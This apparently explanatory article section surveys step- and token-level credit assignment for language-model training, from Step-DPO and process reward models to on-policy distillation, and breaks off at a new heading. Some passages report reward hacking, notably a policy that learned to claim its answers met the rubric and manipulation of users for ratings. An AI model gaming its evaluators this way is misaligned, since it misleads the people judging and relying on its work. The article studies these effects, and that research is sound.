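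A newer variant labels each step by its progress relative to the previous step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses such labels for models that write software tests. The researchers checked 450 of the labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%.

### Step-DPO: two continuations from the same point

Step-DPO compares the first wrong step in a solution with a correct alternative, instead of scoring either one. If $s_{<k}$ are the correct steps before that point, $s_w$ the correct continuation and $s_l$ the wrong one, the loss is

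$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the correct steps treated as part of the prompt. Response B starts correctly with "12/3 = 4" but continues with "4 × 2 = 6" instead of "4 × 2 = 8". The reference model gives Responses A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50, so after "12/3 = 4" it continues correctly with probability 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and wrongly with probability 0.625. If training changes these to 0.857 and 0.143, the implicit rewards with $\beta = 1$ are 0.83 and −1.48, and the loss is 0.10.

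Ordinary DPO on the whole of A and B would give the same loss, because the shared first step cancels. The benefit of Step-DPO therefore comes from how it chooses the pairs. Two solutions sampled separately usually differ from the first line onward. If one of them goes wrong at its eighth step, DPO also lowers the probability of the seven correct steps before it, while Step-DPO lowers only that of the wrong step.

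Step-DPO relies on stronger language models to find the first error, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error explore too little of the space of possible solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains a process reward model without human labels and uses its scores for every step rather than only one.

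### DeepSeek's objections

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy in large-scale training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

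Defining steps became harder as models learned to reason at length. A model like DeepSeek-R1 tries an approach, notices a mistake and goes back. PRM800K's rule of stopping at the first error would reject such a solution before the model corrected it. Math-Shepherd's labels would give the solution some credit, but would also credit errors that the model never corrects.

### How much can outcome labels teach?

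Theory gives another reason to doubt that step labels are worth their cost. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under standard assumptions, training on one score for a whole solution instead of a score for each step increases the amount of data needed by less than earlier analyses suggested.

They assume that a solution's total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. A developer who knows only the totals can look for step rewards whose sums fit them best, using least squares, and then train a policy on the fitted step rewards as if a judge had supplied them. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average according to the fitted rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

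$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled solutions, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $C$ measures how well the old data cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the old policy does.

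$C$ compares the policies at single steps, whereas earlier analyses compared whole sequences. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy takes that option twice as often as the old one at every step, so $C$ is 2 if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. But the new policy's whole sequence is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common as it was under the old policy.

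The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. If the fitted rewards are too high for one step and too low for the next, their total can look accurate until a new policy combines the steps differently. Jia and colleagues show that such errors are limited in situations the old policy visited often. Those situations connect many different beginnings and endings, so large errors in either would make some of the totals wrong.

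The result is less reassuring for language models. As Jia and colleagues note in discussing DPO, the situation at each token includes all the text so far. Different beginnings therefore never lead to the same situation, and $C$ becomes as large as the ratio for whole sequences. The theorem still puts outcome labels roughly level with step labels, but it no longer guarantees that a reasonable amount of data is enough for either. To keep the bound fixed, the number of solutions must also grow with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps, although a better proof might reduce this growth.

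The theorem is also about earning a high total reward, whereas Uesato and colleagues worried about faulty reasoning behind correct answers. If a false statement about the price of a pen doesn't change the total reward, no amount of outcome data will reveal it.

Labels from sampled continuations estimate the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues prove that using this chance as the step's reward can produce a worse policy, while using the change in the chance is safe. In the pen question, suppose half of all attempts succeed from the start. "12/3 = 4" raises the chance to 0.875, so its reward is 0.375. "4 × 2 = 6" lowers the chance to 0.125, so its reward is −0.75. The changes always add up to the final chance minus the starting one, so extra steps don't increase the total reward. If the reward were the chance itself, ten steps at 0.875 would total 8.75 and two would total only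 1.75, so the policy could increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps.

### VeriGate: step scores only when every answer fails

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) accept much of DeepSeek's case and use step scores only when every response in a group fails, since GRPO then gives no training signal. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH prompts before GRPO training and on 39.9% after one pass. On a harder dataset, DAPO-MATH, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

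If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, a process reward model scores every step. VeriGate adds up each step's score and the scores of the steps after it, and then compares these sums across the group. For step $j$ of response $i$, with step scores $r_{i,k}$,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad \hat A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\text{std}(c)}$$

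where $\bar c$ is the average of all the sums in the group, and every token in a step gets that step's advantage. Suppose the policy answers the pen question with B and with another wrong answer, Response F.

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: "12/3 = 4" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.69 |
| B: "4 × 2 = 6" | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| F: "12 + 3 = 15" | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| F: "15 × 2 = 30" | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.74 |

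Training now makes "12/3 = 4" more likely, although neither answer was right. After training on MATH, average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. By contrast, when Agrawal and colleagues combined a response's step scores into one reward and optimised it directly, the scores rose but the share of right answers stayed flat, as DeepSeek had warned.

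Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick which adds the same amount to all the sums for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged. But a stylistic habit that adds 0.1 to every step's score would add 1.0 to the first sum in a ten-step response and only 0.2 in a two-step one, so long responses could still gain. The process reward model's scores also matched correctness well on MATH but badly on the harder datasets, where many correct solutions scored low. VeriGate therefore uses the process reward model mostly on the kind of problem where its scores are least reliable.

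### TIPS: a step judge trained on outcomes

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) address the cost of labels with a method called TIPS. A generative reward model reasons about a solution, labels each step, and gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. GRPO rewards the model only for getting that verdict right. Since checking the steps is a good way to reach the verdict, the model gets better at checking steps too. Uesato and colleagues had noticed this happening by accident, and TIPS makes it a training method.

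ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one.

| Judge | Training labels | ProcessBench score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| The same model with TIPS | Whole solutions, right or wrong | 85.2 |
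| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

TIPS needed only about 3,200 labelled solutions. The first two judges use an older base model and don't write out their reasoning, so the table doesn't show that human step labels are worse. In a fairer test on the non-thinking version of Qwen3-4B, TIPS scored 77.7 and a method based on sampled continuations scored 61.7.

Fan and colleagues also give a bound that shows when this should work. Let $Z$ be the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the judge has represented internally before it starts to write. Then

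$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the judge's initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus a term that grows with its error rate $P_e$ (up to one half), minus the uncertainty that remains even when the step labels are known. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the error term 0.47 bits. If 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain once the steps are known, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about them. If 0.6 bits remain, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Mathematics is close to the first case, but many other tasks are probably closer to the second.

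### A small model rewarded for matching steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared step and outcome rewards in a model with only half a billion parameters. Instead of a learned judge, they used a program that compared the calculations in each response with those in GSM8K's reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for writing far too many. They trained the same model with GRPO on this reward, on the final answer alone, and on mixtures of the two. They also checked whether the working was logically valid on 45 of the test questions.

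| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 questions | Valid working on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid working. The responses were long and repetitive, and sometimes contradicted themselves. The paper's abstract describes these solutions as more valid than those from outcome rewards, but the measurements suggest the opposite. The 90/10 mixture looks like the best compromise, though 45 questions is a small sample.

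Palandye and colleagues averaged the step marks into one number per response, and GRPO applied that number to every token, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that locating errors helps. The gain more likely comes from partial credit, which separates responses that would all have scored zero. The step reward also uses more information, because it needs a full reference solution and not only an answer. It penalises valid alternatives as well. For example, someone who works out that one pen costs 2/3 of a euro and multiplies by 12 gets the right price without writing "12/3 = 4".

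### When to judge the steps

The evidence for step-wise feedback comes mostly from mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) raises this point against the common belief that process reward models beat outcome reward models.

Tasks done by agents, such as searching the web or using software tools, seem well suited to step-wise feedback because they divide into actions. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, since a search that finds nothing, for example, may still have been sensible. Developers have to estimate each action's correctness from how the task turns out.

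*PRO-Step* (2026) shows that a search agent's written reasoning is harder to judge than its searches or answers. A language model labelled the agents' steps, and the researchers agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 runs. In a separate audit by frontier models, agreement measured by kappa was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on written reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. TIPS also helps less with agents. It raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error in an agent's run from 43.7% to 49.1%.

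Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step-wise feedback otherwise. Step-wise feedback suits teaching, where a pupil needs the working as much as the answer. It also suits tasks where the outcome can mislead, such as when an assistant could raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users. The judge must be able to understand the steps, which rules out some technical work where only the result is easy to measure.

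For problems with checkable answers, step scores are most useful for choosing among finished solutions or for training on prompts where the policy always fails. If a program can check an action directly, for instance by testing whether a tool returned the right type of data, the developer doesn't need a learned step judge, which the policy could learn to exploit.

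## Token-wise feedback: marked spans, divided rewards and teacher scores

People rarely label single tokens, because a token such as "of" or "4" means little on its own and a long response contains thousands of tokens. Developers who want a signal for every token usually get it in one of three ways. Annotators mark faulty spans of text, the training code divides a score for the whole response among its tokens, or a second model, the teacher, scores each token that the policy writes.

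### Marking where an answer goes wrong

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators highlight each error in answers to factual questions and label it as one of three types. T5-large, a small language model, wrote each answer from the question and several passages that contained the relevant facts.

| Type of error | Unit that gets a reward | Weight in training |
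|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

All of these units are longer than a token. When two annotators marked the same answer, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement, or whether part of a sentence contained something irrelevant, so Wu and colleagues used those units for the rewards.

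Annotators took about six minutes to mark one answer to a question, about as long as they took to compare four answers to a question in pairs.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The models for irrelevant text and false facts give +1 to a unit without the error and −1 to a unit with it. The model for missing information learns from pairs and gives the whole answer a score. PPO then receives this reward at token $t$:

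$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward from reward model $k$ for unit $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the unit's last token. $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each reward is applied at the end of its unit. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, and is the only term that applies to every token.

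Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence says it takes longer, which is relevant but false, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, so its reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. These separate rewards show where the mistake is, unlike the single score of −0.35 that an ordinary preference reward model gives the whole answer. But they add up to 0.9, even though the answer gets the question wrong.

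### Marked spans against whole-response preferences

On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the policy trained on marked spans 61 times (30.5%) and a policy trained on whole-response preferences 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is better for particular faults. Compared with training on preferences, training on spans gave a more complete answer on 19.5% of questions and a less complete one on 9.5%, and it produced fewer factual errors. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. This may be partly because overall quality is hard to judge when answers have several kinds of fault. The preference reward model picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, while the reward model for missing information picked the more complete one in 70.9%.

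Separate reward models also let developers adjust the balance between qualities. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model that penalized irrelevant text, answers became about 76% longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the one that penalized factual errors, the policy answered more directly but made many things up.

### Reading token scores from a DPO model

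Most preference data contain no marked spans. If a developer has already trained a model on such data with DPO, though, the model provides a score for every token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

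Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a reason to treat each term as a value for its token. Suppose every token has a hidden reward $r$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for those rewards under the KL penalty. Then

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far, and $V^*$ is the average reward still to come, minus the penalty, if the best policy continues from there. A token's score is its own reward plus the change it makes to $V^*$. In the pen question, "6" can score badly even if the reward arrives only at the end, because it rules out the right price. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that scores of this form can represent any token rewards, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy.

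DPO can represent the right token rewards but may not find them. The table gives the scores for the two policies from the earlier DPO example, with $\beta = 1$. The second policy has nearly stopped showing its working.

| Text | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| "12/3 = 4, 4 × 2 =", shared by A and B | −0.36 | −2.44 |
| "8" in A | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "6" in B | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| Total for A | 0.47 | −1.61 |
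| Total for B | −1.83 | −3.91 |

As before, both policies have the same DPO loss, but under the second, the correct working scores worse than the wrong digit. The annotator's choice affects only the gap between the totals for A and B, so a developer who uses these scores as token rewards may penalise text that nobody objected to.

Rafailov and colleagues do report a case in which the scores correctly located errors. They used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the comparisons of Reddit summaries. Then they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The scores changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

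They also tested whether searching for responses with high token scores improves the summaries. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, improved the model's win rates by 10% to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse.

### TDPO: a constraint at every token

Token-level DPO (TDPO) also trains on ordinary pairs. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that a policy trained with DPO drifts from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their method measures this drift at each token and adds it up over the response:

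$$D(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The reference model comes first in this divergence, so $D$ is large when the policy has almost abandoned tokens that the reference model considers likely. TDPO subtracts the difference in drift from the gap in DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \alpha\beta\big[D(y_l) - D(y_w)\big]\Big)$$

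The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint, and Zeng and colleagues mostly used 0.5. In the better of their two versions, the training code treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when computing the update, so the new term acts only through $D(y_l)$ and keeps the policy closer to the reference model at each token of the rejected response.

In the pen question, A and B are identical up to the last digit, so the drift is the same along both. It is 0.74 under the first policy and 2.25 under the second. The difference is zero under each policy, so the two still have the same loss. But the second policy's update now differs from DPO's. Reducing $D(y_l)$ makes the abandoned working more likely again, although this effect is weak once the policy ranks A well above B.

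Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO reached 67.3% accuracy and DPO 59.4% on a set of conversations from Anthropic, measured against the preferred responses. TDPO's responses were also more varied. The advantage may not carry over to other models and tests, since *TGDPO* (2025) reports that TDPO performed very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

As *TGDPO* points out, TDPO has no token-level reward. It controls how far the policy moves at each token but doesn't estimate which tokens are good. *TGDPO*'s method takes token scores from a model already trained on preferences, for example with DPO, and uses them to guide DPO at each token. It beat ordinary DPO by a large margin in the same tests. For this method too, people had judged only pairs of whole responses.

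### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, start with a reward model's single score and divide it in two stages. For each sentence in a response, the method tries several replacements and scores the altered responses. It estimates from the changes how much the sentence influences the score. A procedure based on bargaining theory then turns these influences into a positive number $u_i$ for each sentence, which sets the sentence's share of the total reward $R$:

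$$R_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R, \qquad r_{i,t} = \frac{a_{i,t}}{\sum_k a_{i,k}}\,R_i$$

A small network gives each token a positive number $a_{i,t}$, which sets the token's share of its sentence's reward. The network is trained alongside the policy, without token labels.

Suppose a two-sentence response has a reward of 2.0, and $u$ is 3 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. The sentences receive 1.5 and 0.5. If a false date in the second sentence has 40% of that sentence's token weight, the date receives 0.2. Because every share is positive, the method can give a false statement a small share of a good score but can't penalize it, whereas an annotator's mark could.

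Chen and colleagues divide the reward among sentences first because they think people mostly judge whole claims and instructions. A preference between two responses is already noisy, and dividing it directly into tokens can amplify the noise. In their stress tests, a version with only the token stage was more likely to become unstable early in training. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) similarly rewards short segments because they are more complete in meaning than tokens.

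To test the two stages, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, with the full method, each stage alone, and ordinary RLHF. GPT-4o-mini and a separate reward model then compared the versions' responses. The figures are approximate percentages, and the rest are ties.

| Full method against | GPT-4o-mini: wins | GPT-4o-mini: losses | Reward model: wins | Reward model: losses |
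|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53 | 37 | 51 | 40 |
| Sentence stage only | 55 | 35 | 50 | 45 |
| Token stage only | 49 | 42 | 52 | 44 |

The full method won every comparison, but which stage matters more depends on the judge. The token stage alone came closest to the full method when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, while the sentence stage alone came closest when the reward model did. The method takes more computation than ordinary RLHF, mainly because the reward model has to score all the altered responses.

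### Can a divided reward help without new judgements?

Dividing a score among tokens adds no new human judgement. If the reward model wrongly favours long summaries, for example, dividing its score doesn't correct the mistake. Dividing the score can still help optimisation by placing the reward closer to the text responsible for it.

Wu and colleagues tested something close to this with Perspective, a program that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue prompts that often lead to toxic text. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other gave a reward for each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. These sentence rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so their totals rank continuations in the same order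 as the single reward.

The highest toxicity among four continuations averaged 0.192 before training. It fell to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Since the totals were equivalent, the improvement must have come from the extra intermediate scores, which show where toxicity rises. The program had to score each continuation several times to provide them.

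In *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train search models that write a document's identifier one token at a time. They compared giving one reward for the whole identifier with giving a reward for each token. The token reward depends on how similar the model's internal state is to a stored state from a reference model writing the correct identifier.

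| Reward | MS MARCO, correct first result | Natural Questions, correct first result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole identifier | 39.10% | 48.80% |
| Each token | 39.60% | 50.02% |

The gains are about 0.5 and 1.2 points. Document retrieval should suit token rewards, because the output can be compared with a known correct sequence and an early wrong token can rule out the right document. An essay has no single correct sequence, so these results are weak evidence about open-ended writing.

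### A teacher that scores every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually, the student learns from text the teacher has written. The student may then make a mistake the teacher never makes and end up in a situation the training text didn't cover. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score the student's own responses.

In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the student writes a response and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the same tokens. Both models see the same text up to that point. The score for a token is

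$$s_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The optimiser uses this score as the token's advantage.

Suppose the student gives each token in its answer to the pen question the same probability as the reference model does, while the teacher would almost always write "8" after "4 × 2 =".

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" at the start | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
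| Each later token up to the last "=" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "6" | 0.625 | 0.01 | −4.14 |
| "8", if the student writes it instead | 0.375 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The wrong digit gets a large negative score, while the correct steps before it get scores close to zero. Nobody has to mark the digit or supply the right price. A pass-or-fail check of the same response would give every token the same negative signal.

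The student's average score at the last digit is 0.625 × (−4.14) + 0.375 × 0.97, or about −2.22. This is the negative of the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at that position. The average is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

### What the teacher saves in compute

The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, used this method to train a small model on reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their results on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used. In all three rows, training starts with ordinary distillation.

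| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation only | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result in about a tenth of the computing time. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. Ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts had brought the model to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on about 77,000 prompts, raised it to 70%. Reaching 70% by continuing ordinary distillation would have taken an estimated 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation the teacher would need to write the training text. Both figures are extrapolations from smaller runs, because the company never trained on the 2 million prompts it thought would be necessary.

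These figures also leave out the work of training the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level about 7 to 10 times faster, because it only had to learn a good way of solving the problems that reinforcement learning had already found. Distillation saves work overall if a suitable teacher already exists or can be used to train many students.

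### Where imitation and evaluation come apart

The teacher's score measures how closely the student's choice matches the teacher's, not how good the choice is. Suppose the teacher usually gives bare prices and starts with "12" only 10% of the time. The student starts with "12" 80% of the time, so the token gets a score of log(0.10/0.80), or −2.08. Training would discourage showing the working, even though it is correct and the user may want it.

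A wrong final answer can also go unpenalised. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised tokens that led the student towards this approach, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Penalising the point where the reasoning goes wrong is useful, but a low penalty on the answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

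The company calls the score "unhackable", in the sense that matching the teacher always means doing what the teacher considers likely. The student can't learn to fool a separate reward model, but it can still learn the teacher's mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the teacher may also be less reliable than usual after the student makes a mistake.

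They describe another problem with scoring only the token that the student wrote, which is that a negative score doesn't show what to write instead. The update raises the student's internal scores for the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. If the student gave "6" a probability of 0.625, "7" a probability of 0.374 and "8" only 0.001, penalising "6" would raise the score of "7" 374 times as much as that of "8". Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for all tokens, or for the teacher's most likely ones, avoids this but takes more computation and memory.

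In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher's token choices help a student before any training. They used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters as the student and one with 4 billion as the teacher. The models' preferred next tokens differed at 13.93% of positions in the student's solutions to mathematics problems. They then had the student write new solutions, replacing some of its tokens with the teacher's choices where the models differed.

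| Tokens replaced per solution | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| About 23, chosen at random | 36.1% |
| About 103, chosen at random | 52.0% |
| About 408, or 90% of disagreements | 74.5% |
| Teacher working alone | 76.9% |

With 23 to 26 replacements, picking the positions where the models disagreed most gave 15 to 18 points more than picking at random. The teacher's choices therefore help on average, but some help much more than others. They can also do harm. In 16 attempts at problems that the student could solve and the teacher could not, the replacements reduced the number of right answers from five to three. The sample is tiny, but the drop is what one would expect from imitating the teacher.

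Training captured only part of this value. After on-policy distillation, the student agreed with the teacher at about 35.5% of the positions where they had differed, but new disagreements appeared elsewhere, equal to 12.9% of the original number. Li and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes stayed flat or fell while agreement increased, so a developer can't judge the training by agreement alone.

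### When distillation levels off

A student that can only approach its teacher should eventually stop improving. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OPD Before RL* on tasks scored with rubrics, such as health advice. The teacher reads the prompt and its rubric, while the student sees only the prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on responses the student generates. In a second stage, GRPO trains the student directly on rubric scores from a judge model.

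The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on prompts held out from training. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, with instructions not to give a response credit for merely claiming to meet a criterion.

| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| On-policy distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| Imitating the teacher's responses, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
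| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored highest on all three tests, and also for the two other students that Wang and colleagues trained. During training, distillation's scores levelled off well below the teacher's and stayed below those of reinforcement learning alone. They argue that distillation levels off because it trains the student to imitate the teacher, not to optimise the rubric score.

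Both of those gaps have other possible causes. The teacher had access to the rubric when it answered, so a student without the rubric would probably score lower however well it learned. The judge used to compare the methods during training also supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, which gave that method an advantage. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, distillation alone matched reinforcement learning on HealthBench and beat it on RubricHub Science. The better evidence for a ceiling is that reinforcement learning kept improving the students after distillation no longer did.

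The first stage also affected how the policy earned its rewards later. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on RubricHub Science, the policy that had first imitated whole responses had learned to state that its answers were correct or met the rubric. A search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for the policy that had started with on-policy distillation. When the judge had instructions to ignore these claims, the first policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

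### When developers choose token signals

Marked spans suit long answers that mix good and bad statements, provided annotators can say where the faults are. They are also useful if the developer wants to weight some faults more heavily than others. They are less suitable for an essay that is dull throughout, because the dullness isn't confined to particular spans.

Dividing a reward is an option when a developer has only judgements of whole responses and training on them is unstable. It needs no new labels, but the evidence that it improves responses is modest, so it is worth comparing with ordinary RLHF before committing to the extra computation. If the preferences are noisy, dividing the reward among sentences or short segments is a safer starting point than dividing it among single tokens.

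Teacher scores are the most practical choice for training a smaller model when a better one already exists. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have all reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it. The developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Comparing the two models' probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

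The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which the teacher is a version of the student that can see extra information, such as a worked solution.

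Developers can use the teacher's score alone or add it to another reward, and LMSYS (2026) describes training software that supports both. The score alone is enough to pass on a habit such as shorter reasoning. If the student is meant to surpass its teacher, the developer also needs a reward from another source, such as an answer check or a rubric score.

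## Several kinds in one recipe: Nemotron 3 Nano and its successors

Developers of recent models usually combine several kinds of feedback. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how this works for a small model, which has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA first used reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, mostly with automatic checks. It then trained the model on chat prompts, and a reward model judged the responses. In this second stage, a judgement changes form several times before it affects the policy.

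### A judge that writes three numbers

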